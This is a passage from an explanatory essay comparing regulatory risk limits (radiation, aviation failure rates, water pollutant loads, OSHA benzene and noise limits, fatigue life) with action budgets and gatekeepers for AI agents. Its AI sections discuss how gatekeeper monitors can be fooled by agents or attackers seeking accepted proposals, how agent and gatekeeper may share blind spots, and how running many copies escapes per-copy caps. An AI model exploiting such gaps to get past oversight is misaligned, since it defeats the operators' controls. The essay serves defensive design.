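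The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objects that the NRC accepts the science but rejects the conclusion that follows from it. In the group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, welcomes the NRC's reaffirmation that cancer risk is proportional to dose, but argues that the new rule would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". He told Texas Public Radio that companies would lose their incentive to maintain the practices that have kept doses very low.

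The NRC replies that the caps are unchanged, that existing programmes would already comply, and that employers may always do more than the rules require. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors and expects companies that design new, smaller ones to benefit most.

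Lyman is right that the linear model gives a reason to reduce doses below the cap, and the NRC's own price of $5,200 per person-rem avoided applies at every dose. But the model doesn't imply a duty to reduce doses at any cost, and a published price is a clearer rule than an inspector's sense of what is reasonable. The proposal's weakness is that it puts the price in guidance, as one acceptable method among several. There, the figure gives employers a defence for refusing expensive measures, but it is much less clear that it would oblige them to adopt cheap ones. And since most companies now spend more than $5,200 to avoid a person-rem, one that adopted the official figure could cut its spending and let doses rise without breaking any rule.

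The NRC expects the industry to save about $9.5 million a year, an amount that Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, called "quite small" in Nuclear News. He thinks workers could cancel out the savings by demanding more pay if their doses rose even slightly. Martinez supports the change to a graded approach but worries that employers may start offering workers rewards for taking higher doses.

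Removing ALARA would also weaken the case for the cap. In 1977, ICRP defended its 50 mSv limit on the ground that average doses would be a tenth of that. Lowering the limit seems unnecessary while ALARA keeps nearly everyone far below it, but would seem more pressing if ALARA were removed.

The change was still a proposal in autumn 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gave 23 November as the executive order's deadline for finished rules. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that tracks the NRC's schedule, listed 31 December as the date for the final radiation rule, but by 1 September it had changed that to 17 February 2027.

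### Setting the cap of an AI budget

An operator can set an action budget by following the same steps, starting with a written statement of the risk it will tolerate. Suppose a company lets an agent email customers without review and will accept a 1% chance per year that it discloses confidential data. If tests suggest a 1 in 200,000 chance of disclosure per email, the cap is 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 emails a year. If the company records this reasoning with the cap, anyone who thinks 2,000 is wrong can say whether they dispute the 1% or the 1 in 200,000.

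The written risk needs a period as well, since 1% a year is nearly 10% over ten years.

The 1% cap can be judged against the record of the people who did the job before, which is the nearest equivalent of other industries' death rates. If the company's own staff leak data about once in a hundred years of comparable work, a 1% risk per year is no worse than what the company already accepts. The company should make that comparison for an agent that uses its whole budget. Comparing staff with an average agent would repeat ICRP's 1977 argument, which holds only while something other than the cap keeps usage low.

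The estimate of 1 in 200,000 is much less certain than the risk estimates used in radiation protection, where researchers have followed exposed people for decades. The company should decide in advance to adjust the cap whenever the estimate changes, because after a year of sending 2,000 emails, many people there will have reasons to keep the cap where it is. If experience shows that the real figure is 1 in 50,000, the cap should fall to 500 emails.

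The remaining decision is whether to push usage below the cap. There is a good case for this, because an agent that sends 1,500 necessary emails and 500 pointless ones is within its budget but has taken a quarter of its risk for nothing. The NRC's experience suggests putting a price on the risk instead of giving an instruction to send as few emails as reasonably possible. If a leak would cost £1 million, each email carries an expected loss of £5, so a check that prevents nearly all leaks is worth buying at £2 per email but not at £20. If nobody can credibly estimate the loss, the company could borrow the graded approach and require, for example, an individual log of every email after 200 and a written explanation after 1,000. Those steps would not make any single email safer, but they would ensure that someone examined the agent's usage well before it reached 2,000.

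## Dividing a permitted total: risk per flight hour and pollutant loads

The cap of 2,000 emails in the previous section applied to a single agent. Most caps cover many sources of harm, so someone has to decide how much of the total each source may use. Aircraft regulators divide a tolerable accident rate equally among the possible failures. US water regulators give cities, factories and farms different shares of a permitted quantity of pollution, and hold some of it in reserve.

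### One in a billion per flight hour

When British authorities certified Concorde, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe. The British calculation had three steps.

1. The overall rate of severe accidents was 1 in a million per hour, or 10⁻⁶.
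2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, so all systems together received 10⁻⁷.
3. The authorities assumed that systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion per hour.

The FAA calls each of these ways a failure condition. One example is the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of broken parts caused it.

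*AMJ25.1309 Change15*, older European guidance with the same calculation, admits that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. Without that figure, engineers would have to analyse all of an aircraft's systems together to tell whether it met the 10⁻⁷ target. A fixed share lets brake engineers check their own work without waiting for the autopilot team.

By the union bound, the total stays within 10⁻⁷ if there are no more than 100 failure conditions and each stays within its 10⁻⁹ share. An aircraft with 200 could reach 2 × 10⁻⁷. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA also accepts calculated results up to three times the target, so even 100 compliant conditions could add up to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

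Engineers can divide a share further. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the main system fails after its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the backup is out of order one-thousandth of the time, the main system may fail once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the main system fails ten times as often, the backup may be out of order only a tenth as much. This multiplication is valid only if nothing disables both at once. The FAA therefore also forbids, with narrow exceptions, designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, even if the calculated probability of that failure is low.

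### Severity classes

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies only to the worst failures. The FAA and European guidance sort failure conditions into the same five classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
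| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The permitted probability of a failure becomes a hundred times smaller with each step up in severity from minor. Manufacturers do not have to prove the figure for minor failures, so their analysis concentrates on the failures that would do the most harm. Each level also has its own allowance, so frequent small faults cannot use up the allowance for fatal ones, or the reverse. An AI agent could likewise have a separate budget for each level of severity, such as one for badly worded replies, one for wrong refunds and one for leaks of medical records.

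### Why a constant rate allows more accidents

A limit per flight hour does not limit the total number of accidents. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. At one in a billion per hour, a single failure condition has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once, which implies roughly 100 million flight hours. If all 100 conditions used their full share, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophic failures. A fleet twice as large could expect twenty, even though every aircraft would still comply. To keep the expected number at ten, regulators would have to halve every share.

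The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It also defines an acceptable catastrophic failure in words, as one that nobody expects to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. That definition becomes stricter as a fleet grows, while the numerical limit of one in a billion per flight hour does not change. If a type flies a billion hours, a failure at exactly that limit has a 63% chance of happening at least once. The FAA partly closes this gap by treating the number as insufficient evidence whenever experience shows that the failure can happen.

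A rate is still reasonable for aviation, because more flights bring more benefit and each passenger's risk stays the same. It would be a poor choice where the damage falls on something that doesn't grow, such as a lake.

### Total maximum daily loads

Under the US Clean Water Act, when ordinary pollution permits fail to make a water body clean enough, the state must calculate a total maximum daily load. This is the most of a given pollutant that the water can receive and still meet its quality standard. If the state's calculation is inadequate, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must make its own. The regulator then divides the load:

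total load = permitted sources + diffuse sources + margin of safety

Permitted sources are mostly pipes, such as the outflow of a sewage plant, and each one's permit can include its share as a binding limit. Diffuse sources include rain washing fertiliser off fields. The margin of safety covers uncertainty about how much pollution the water can bear. Regulators can reserve an explicit amount for it or build it in by making cautious assumptions throughout the calculation.

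Suppose a lake can take 1,000 kg of phosphorus a year and still meet its water quality standard. The state might allot 300 kg to sewage plants and 600 kg to farmland, and keep 100 kg as a margin. If the lake turns out to tolerate only 950 kg, it still meets the standard. A margin built into cautious assumptions can give the same protection, but outsiders have trouble seeing how large it is or noticing when someone has used it up.

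If a new town then needs to discharge 20 kg, another source has to give up 20 kg, unless the state has set aside a reserve for growth. This is the main difference between a pollutant load limit and a rate per flight hour.

### Chesapeake Bay

The largest such load applies to Chesapeake Bay, on the US east coast. Nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae, which use up oxygen as they decay, and sediment clouds the water. The EPA set loads for all three in 2010 and divided them among six states and Washington, D.C. River basins that contributed most to the bay's problems had to make the largest cuts, and a pound of nitrogen counted for more if most of it would reach the bay. Each state then divided its share among its towns, industries and farms.

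The states were supposed to have all the necessary measures in place by 2025. CoastTV's *Bay watershed meets sediment goal, extends pollution reduction timeline* reports the results estimated by the Chesapeake Bay Program, the partnership that runs the clean-up.

| Pollutant | 2009 | 2025 | Target | Share of planned cut achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, million pounds | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
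| Phosphorus, million pounds | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment, billion pounds | 18.8 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 100% |

Nitrogen was still 33 million pounds, or 15%, above its target. Upgrades to sewage plants, which have permits, had produced 64% of the nitrogen cuts since 2009. Much of the remaining nitrogen comes from farms and storm water, and most farm runoff needs no federal permit. Regulators could easily allot a share to these diffuse sources, but they had no way to enforce it as directly as they could through a permit.

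A permitted total can also be exceeded when some participants meet or nearly meet their shares. According to Fox 5 DC's *Maryland says it hit nearly every Chesapeake Bay pollution target*, Maryland achieved 99% of its nitrogen goal and all of its phosphorus and sediment goals. But the bay receives nitrogen from every participant, so Maryland's reductions could not make up for the shortfall elsewhere.

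Nobody can meter every field, so the tracking relies on a computer model and water samples. In WBOC's *Maryland celebrates hitting Bay pollution goals*, Robert Newberry, president of a local fisheries association, disputes the figures because watermen saw murky water and dead zones all summer. A separate assessment by the University of Maryland partly supports each side. WVTF's *Chesapeake Bay earns its best grade ever on annual report card* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the university graded the bay's 2025 condition at 56%, the best in four decades of data. But water clarity was still getting worse, even though the tracking figures showed that the sediment target had been met, and scientists do not know exactly why.

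An agreement revised in December 2025 replaced the missed deadline with a later one. The states will keep working toward the old targets until 2030, while new ones are prepared for 2040. Virginia has gained more than 3 million people since the first bay agreement in 1983 and expects another million by 2040, so pollution per person has to fall just to keep the total from rising. President Trump has also repealed an executive order that had helped coordinate the clean-up.

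### The rule of three

Water regulators can take samples to check pollutant loads, but a share of the permitted risk as small as one in a billion per flight hour is much harder to check, because a failure that rare will almost never appear in a test.

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without failing. If its true chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

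1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a system that completes n trials without a failure has a 95% upper bound of 3/n on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. For example, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule for this purpose. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

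A clean record is evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a drug trial looked for side effects and how long it followed the patients. The trials must also resemble the way the drug is used in practice.

In the earlier example, the company estimated a 1 in 200,000 chance that its agent would leak confidential data in any one email. To support that figure with a clean record, it would need 600,000 realistic test emails without a leak. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion per hour in the same way would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

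### Why software cannot be tested to one in a billion

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible solutions to this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

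Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six real programs. In one program, the trend would have reached the required level only after 23 faults were removed, and finding the twenty-third alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

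Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence is hard to show. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would again require the same impossibly long test.

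Past success is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no previous knowledge, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. By the same reasoning, even if a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next one falls short.

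Systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as flying. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3. Computing has become much cheaper since then. Reviewing their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They think the limit now comes from other doubts, such as whether the program that marks each result right or wrong is reliable. They also deny ever proposing a fixed number beyond which testing is useless, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

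### What aviation does instead

Regulators control how developers write and check flight software, an approach called development assurance, rather than asking manufacturers to show by testing that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Software gets a level based on the severity of the worst failure it could contribute to, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect, and lower levels require less. At level A, developers must trace the code to written requirements, and their tests must show that each condition in every decision can by itself change that decision's outcome. Much of the work must also be checked by someone other than the person who did it.

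This process does not produce a failure rate. The sum that leads to one in a billion covers hardware failures, whose rates engineers can estimate from service records, but includes no figure for software errors.

Littlewood and Strigini find this unsatisfactory. In their paraphrase, which some people called a caricature, the authorities demand a very low failure probability, find that nobody can prove the software meets it, and certify the software by another method that is not good enough. Defenders of the system argue that because nobody can prove such a low probability, regulators should judge the development process instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice makes software more likely to be free of serious faults, but does not show that any remaining faults will cause failures at some particular low rate. They also complain that the industry has collected little evidence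 on which practices work.

The FAA can cite the safety record of aircraft in service, which it considers acceptable, and that is a serious argument. But the record covers narrowly specified programs, usually changed in small steps and combined with backups, and it became available only after the aircraft had flown.

### What a tiny error rate would have to rest on

Suppose a supplier claims that its gatekeeper wrongly approves only one in a million harmful actions. To support that claim by the rule of three, the supplier would need to test 3 million harmful proposals and have all of them blocked. Running the tests would take only about three and a half days at a tenth of a second each, but someone would also have to confirm that each proposal is harmful, which would take 50,000 hours at one minute each.

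The test also has to resemble actual use, which is difficult if an agent or attacker is looking for proposals that the gatekeeper will accept. Each new version of the gatekeeper needs new evidence, because an update that fixes one mistake can introduce others.

A formal proof needs no sample of test cases, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In Dalrymple's designs, the description is the world model. Development assurance would help with the ordinary code around a gatekeeper, but less with a language model inside the gatekeeper, since nobody can trace billions of learned numbers to written requirements.

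An operator can accept a less reliable gatekeeper if the agent itself rarely proposes anything harmful. If the agent proposes something harmful once in 1,000 actions and the gatekeeper misses one harmful proposal in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million actions. Checking that miss rate takes only 3,000 harmful proposals. However, they have to be like the ones this agent would make, and it would take 3 million actions to produce that many, as many as testing the agent and gatekeeper together. Invented examples are quicker to obtain, but the gatekeeper may catch them more easily than real ones. If the agent and the gatekeeper share an underlying model, they may also share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

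The operator should therefore deduct from the budget the risk per action that the evidence supports. Suppose the gatekeeper has blocked all 30,000 realistic harmful proposals in a test, and the operator will accept a 1% risk of serious harm per year. The bound on the miss rate is 1 in 10,000. If the operator knows nothing about how often the agent proposes harm, each action counts as a 1 in 10,000 risk, and the budget allows 100 actions a year. The supplier's claim of one in a million would have allowed 10,000. Good evidence that at most one proposal in 100 is harmful would also raise the limit to 10,000, provided the harmful proposals are no harder to catch than the test cases.

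These figures use the rule's 95% confidence level, so a gatekeeper somewhat worse than the bound still had almost a 1 in 20 chance of passing. An operator who wants 99.9% confidence can replace 3/n with about 7/n, which cuts the 100 actions to about 43.

For catastrophic actions, the FAA's ban on single points of failure is a better guide than any of these numbers. If an agent could wipe a hospital's records, there should be a second safeguard that does not depend on the gatekeeper, such as a backup the agent cannot delete.

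## Averages, short-term limits and ceilings in the workplace

After setting a cap and dividing it, a regulator still has to choose the period over which exposure is added up. Under the US annual limit, a radiation worker could legally receive the whole 50 mSv in one afternoon. That does little to change the risk of cancer if the risk depends only on the accumulated dose, but many chemicals cause both immediate and long-term harm. Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, can cause leukaemia after years of exposure. At high concentrations it also makes people dizzy within minutes and can knock them unconscious. A period long enough for limiting the risk of leukaemia is far too long for preventing these immediate effects.

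The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, therefore uses three kinds of limit for chemicals in the air.

- An 8-hour time-weighted average caps the average concentration over a shift, counting each level in proportion to how long it lasted. It mainly addresses harm that builds up slowly, such as cancer.
- A short-term exposure limit caps the average over any 15 minutes. It addresses the effects of brief, intense exposure, such as dizziness.
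- A ceiling applies to the concentration at every moment. It suits substances that injure almost at once, such as chlorine, which burns the eyes and lungs and has a ceiling of 1 part per million (ppm).

A ceiling can be less strict in practice, because *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) allows a 15-minute average if an employer cannot measure the concentration from moment to moment. One minute of chlorine at 15 ppm followed by 14 minutes of clean air would then average 1 ppm and pass.

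### A shift that passes one limit and fails another

To calculate the 8-hour average E, the employer multiplies each concentration C by the number of hours T that it lasted, adds the products and divides by eight:

E = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) ÷ 8

A worker who is exposed to a substance at 150 ppm for two hours, 75 ppm for two hours and 50 ppm for four hours has an eight-hour average exposure of (300 + 150 + 200) ÷ 8 = 81.25 ppm. That is acceptable if the limit on the average is 100 ppm, even though the worker spent two hours well above 100 ppm.

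The sum in brackets is a running total, so an 8-hour average is a cumulative limit with a window of one shift. A limit of 1 ppm on the average gives the worker a budget of 8 ppm-hours. The worker could use all of it in 15 minutes at 32 ppm and breathe clean air for the rest of the shift.

The eCFR's *Benzene* sets an 8-hour limit of 1 ppm and a 15-minute limit of 5 ppm for benzene. Suppose a worker spends 15 minutes cleaning a tank where the air contains 12 ppm, and the other 7.75 hours of the shift in air containing 0.4 ppm.

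1. The tank contributes 0.25 × 12 = 3 ppm-hours.
2. The rest of the shift contributes 7.75 × 0.4 = 3.1 ppm-hours.
3. The 8-hour average is 6.1 ÷ 8 = 0.76 ppm, which is within the limit of 1 ppm.
4. The average during the 15 minutes at the tank is 12 ppm, more than twice the limit of 5 ppm.

The short-term limit alone would be just as inadequate. A worker who breathed 4 ppm all day would stay within it in every 15-minute period but still receive four times the permitted average.

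The 15-minute rule applies to any 15-minute period, whenever it starts. If the employer checked only fixed quarter-hours, such as 9:00 to 9:15, a 15-minute exposure to 10 ppm that began halfway through one of them would average 5 ppm in each of two quarter-hours and pass both checks, even though it averaged 10 ppm over its own 15 minutes.

An older set of benzene limits still covers some work outside the main standard, such as oil and gas drilling. OSHA's *Table Z-2* sets an average of 10 ppm, a ceiling of 25 ppm, and a peak of 50 ppm that may last up to 10 minutes in a shift. Exposure during the rest of the shift must be low enough to keep the average within 10 ppm. The reduction needed is small, because ten minutes at 50 ppm use about 8 of the day's 80 ppm-hours, which leaves an average of about 9.1 ppm for the remaining time. Exposure to 60 ppm breaks the peak limit however clean the air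 is for the rest of the shift.

### Noise dose

Noise needs a different calculation because decibels are logarithmic, so a simple average of decibel readings would understate the loud periods. Instead, regulators compare the time a worker spends at each level with the time allowed there. The eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure* gives the formula for the daily noise dose D, in percent:

D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ)

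Here C is the number of hours spent at one sound level, and T is the number of hours that would use up the whole day's allowance at that level. OSHA allows eight hours at 90 dBA, which are decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of the human ear, and halves the time for every 5 decibels above that. This step is the exchange rate. For a sound level L, the allowed time is:

T = 8 ÷ 2^((L − 90)/5)

A worker may therefore spend four hours at 95 dBA or eight hours at 90 dBA. A worker who spends four hours at each level receives 100 × (4/4 + 4/8) = 150% of the limit.

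The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute that recommends standards to OSHA, proposes a stricter limit. *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) allows eight hours at 85 dBA and halves the time for every 3-decibel increase. This allows about 48 minutes at 95 dBA or two and a half hours at 90 dBA, so the same shift, with four hours at each level, gives a dose of about 660%.

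Recalculating the shift with each change separately shows how much the two changes reinforce each other.

| Level allowed for eight hours | Time halves every 5 decibels | Time halves every 3 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 90 dBA | 150% (OSHA) | 209% |
| 85 dBA | 300% | 663% (NIOSH) |

The 3-decibel rate is based on the assumption that equal amounts of sound energy cause equal hearing loss, however the energy is spread over the day. Adding 3 decibels doubles the energy, so the allowed time has to halve. Adding 5 decibels roughly triples the energy, but OSHA only halves the time. The justification is that workplace noise is intermittent and the ear partly recovers during the breaks.

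OSHA's rule applies the same limits whether or not the noise is interrupted. According to NIOSH, a scientific committee in 1965 based its criteria on temporary hearing loss and assumed regularly spaced bursts of noise with enough quiet between them for hearing to recover. Other groups found these criteria too complicated to use and simplified them. The present noise limits, which the Labor Department issued in 1969, no longer treated intermittent noise separately and applied the 5-decibel rate to continuous noise as well.

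There is some evidence that hearing recovers during quiet periods. Animals lose less hearing when the noise is interrupted, and a few older studies of miners and forestry workers found less damage than the energy rule predicts. But NIOSH's own two studies of intermittently exposed workers did not confirm this, and the quieter periods in factories are often still noisy and unevenly spaced. NIOSH recommended a 5-decibel exchange rate in 1972 but moved to 3 decibels as evidence accumulated. It concedes that 3 decibels may be somewhat too cautious for truly intermittent noise. That seems better than allowing more exposure on the assumption of rest that the worker may not have had.

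Under the energy rule, 250 working days at 85 dBA equal a single eight-hour day at about 109 dBA. There is no good reason to think the two do the same damage, because the evidence for the rule came from people exposed every working day for months or years. The researchers Ward and Turner, whom NIOSH cites, advise adding up energy only within one day.

A steep exchange rate can also make a ceiling unnecessary. At 115 dBA, OSHA allows 15 minutes a day, while NIOSH's formula allows about 28 seconds. NIOSH therefore sees no need for a separate ceiling on continuous noise. For sudden noises such as hammer blows, it keeps the customary ceiling of 140 decibels, although Ward described that number as "little more than a guess" when it was first proposed.

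### A daily limit in place of a lifetime total

Hearing loss and cancer depend on many years of exposure, but OSHA's limits for noise and chemicals reset each shift. Employers must keep noise measurements for only two years. For benzene, they may take samples that represent everyone doing the same job in the same area, so many workers have no individual measurements to add up. Employers can usually stop measuring benzene if the average is below 0.5 ppm. The closest thing to a lifetime record comes from the medical examination for more heavily exposed workers, when the doctor asks about past exposure to benzene.

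OSHA accounts for lifetime exposure when it sets the daily limit. The law requires it to protect, as far as feasible, even a worker regularly exposed "for the period of his working life". OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains that the agency usually assumes a working life of 45 years and estimates the risk from a whole career at each limit it is considering. For benzene, a worker who stays within the 1 ppm daily limit for 45 years cannot accumulate more than 45 ppm-years, although OSHA never checks anyone's total.

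This arrangement is cheap and easy to enforce, because an inspector can check compliance from one day's samples without knowing where anyone worked before. It is also strict towards people who spend only a few years in the job. But it cannot account for a worker's past exposure. Suppose someone spent 20 years at benzene's old limit of 10 ppm and then 25 years at the new limit of 1 ppm. Their total would be 225 ppm-years, five times the figure for a full career at the new limit, even though they were within the legal limit every day.

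Noise limits rest on a similar assumption, with a 40-year career. NIOSH estimates that 8% of workers exposed to 85 dBA over that time would develop significant hearing loss because of the noise, compared with 25% at OSHA's limit of 90 dBA.

### The Benzene decision

In the 1970s, OSHA tried to cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. It had found that benzene causes leukaemia and had found no evidence of a safe level, so it chose the lowest limit it considered feasible. Industry groups sued. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case.

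A plurality of the justices concluded that the law required workplaces to be safe but not risk-free. Before lowering a limit, OSHA had to show that workers faced a significant risk under the existing one, and it had made no such finding for 10 ppm. The justices wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour that is 2% benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, they wrote, a reasonable person might well want to reduce the risk.

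The court said the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA adopted the second example as its working benchmark. It treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over 45 years as clearly significant, and has suggested much smaller risks could qualify. A career risk of one in 1,000, spread evenly over 250 working days a year, is about one in 11 million per day, so an inspector who considered each day separately would never find a significant risk.

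The benchmark is far stricter than the US radiation limit, which would permit an added risk of about one in eight over a 50-year career. However, the benchmark of one in 1,000 determines when OSHA may act and does not limit the risk that remains afterwards. The agency must also show that employers can technically and economically meet a new limit, and it often has to stop at the lowest feasible level. For hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at its limit of 5 micrograms per cubic metre would still cause more than 10 cases per 1,000 workers.

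### How current the limits are

OSHA now enforces the 1 ppm limit for benzene, but most of its limits are much older. In 1971 it adopted about 400 of them from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association. These limits were based largely on immediate effects, with little attention to diseases that develop over decades.

In 1989 OSHA tried to update its exposure limits in a single rule, lowering 212 limits and adding 164 new ones. Industry groups and unions challenged only 23 of the 428 limits in the rule, but in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all of them. It held that OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk or that each affected industry could comply. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) formally revoked the new limits, and employers went back to the old ones.

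OSHA says on its website that many of its limits are outdated and inadequate, and recommends that employers consider stricter ones from other bodies. The gap can be wide even where OSHA's standard is newer. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Impact of Revising the Benzene Threshold Exposure Limit* (2022) reports that ACGIH proposed benzene limits of 0.02 ppm as an 8-hour average and 0.1 ppm over 15 minutes, each one-fiftieth of OSHA's limit. ACGIH considers only health, while OSHA has to prove that industry can comply.

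### Three limits for an AI agent

The operator of an agent that issues refunds could set the same three kinds of limit, such as £500 per refund, £2,000 in any 15 minutes and £20,000 a month.

With only the £500 ceiling, the agent could issue a thousand refunds overnight and lose £500,000. With only the burst limit, it could pay out £2,000 every 15 minutes, or £192,000 a day. With only the monthly total, it could lose all £20,000 in one mistaken refund on the first morning. Charging larger refunds against the budget at a steeply rising rate could replace the ceiling, as NIOSH's exchange rate does for continuous noise, but a ceiling is easier to explain and check.

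The burst window should depend on how quickly people can notice a problem and stop the agent. If that takes an hour, they need to know how much the agent can lose in an hour, which a 15-minute limit bounds only indirectly. The limit should also apply to every window, whenever it starts, or an agent could use one allowance at 9:14 and another at 9:15.

An operator could follow OSHA and replace the longer total with a daily cap calculated from the agent's expected period of service, which would avoid the need for a long-term ledger. The cap would limit the total only if the operator also fixed the number of copies of the agent and the date on which they stop. OSHA's method works because a career ends and a worker cannot be in two places at once, whereas an agent may run indefinitely and its operator can start a hundred copies in an afternoon, each with its own daily cap.

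## Counting cycles until a part is retired

A factory worker's exposure limits for noise and benzene reset every shift, but a disk in a jet engine has a single limit for its whole life, counted in flights. When the disk reaches that limit, the airline must remove it permanently, even if it looks perfect.

The reason is metal fatigue. Metal that repeatedly carries a heavy load develops tiny cracks, which grow with each further load until the part breaks, just as a paper clip breaks if someone bends it back and forth enough times. An engine disk goes through such a load on every flight as it speeds up, heats up, slows down and cools. Engineers therefore count flight cycles. One cycle is normally a complete flight, from engine start-up to shutdown, and the number of cycles usually matters much more for this kind of damage than the length of each flight.

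### Aloha Airlines flight 243

An airliner's cabin goes through a similar cycle. Pressurising it after take-off strains the fuselage much as air strains the skin of a balloon, a comparison the Los Angeles Times (1988) made after an accident in Hawaii.

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. The escaping air swept a flight attendant overboard, and eight other people suffered serious injuries before the pilots landed on Maui. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident, puts the aircraft's age at 35,496 flight hours and 89,680 flight cycles, so its average flight had lasted only about 24 minutes.

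Boeing recommended a thorough structural inspection every 20,000 flight hours, and Aloha's interval was 15,000 hours. The federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1989), explained in a letter to the airline that Boeing had assumed flights of a more typical length. Aloha's flights were shorter, so its aircraft made more of them in the same number of hours, and its interval was not necessarily stricter.

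| | Boeing's plan | Aloha's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours between inspections | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Cycles per flight hour | About 1.5 | About 3 |
| Cycles between inspections | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |

Aloha's aircraft therefore went through 50% more cycles between inspections. Some of those cycles were milder than usual, because the cabin is not always fully pressurised on short flights. Even after adjusting for this, the NTSB found that Aloha's aircraft were accumulating cycles faster than any other 737s.

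Corrosion was also a cause. On early 737s, glue was supposed to carry the load between overlapping fuselage panels. Where the glue failed, moisture corroded the joint and the rivets took the load, so cracks formed at many neighbouring rivets and joined up. Corrosion depends on age and climate as well as use, so the NTSB wanted inspection intervals capped by cycles for airlines that make short flights and by calendar time for airlines that fly little.

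Inspectors also missed cracks they could have found. Five months before the accident, Aloha's staff had inspected a different joint on the same aircraft. That joint already had cracks of about 0.09 to 0.13 inches, and the electrical test they were supposed to use reliably detected any over 0.08. They either skipped the test or did it badly. The FAA order behind the inspection required a close look at about 1,300 rivets, and the NTSB noted that people who examine one sound rivet after another come to expect no cracks. The order did not cover the joint that failed in flight, although Boeing had recommended inspecting it. NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* lists this omission among the contributing causes.

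The best argument for retiring the most dangerous parts, such as disks, after a fixed number of cycles is that the airline then does not have to rely on a tired inspector to notice a crack.

### From a flight profile to an approved life

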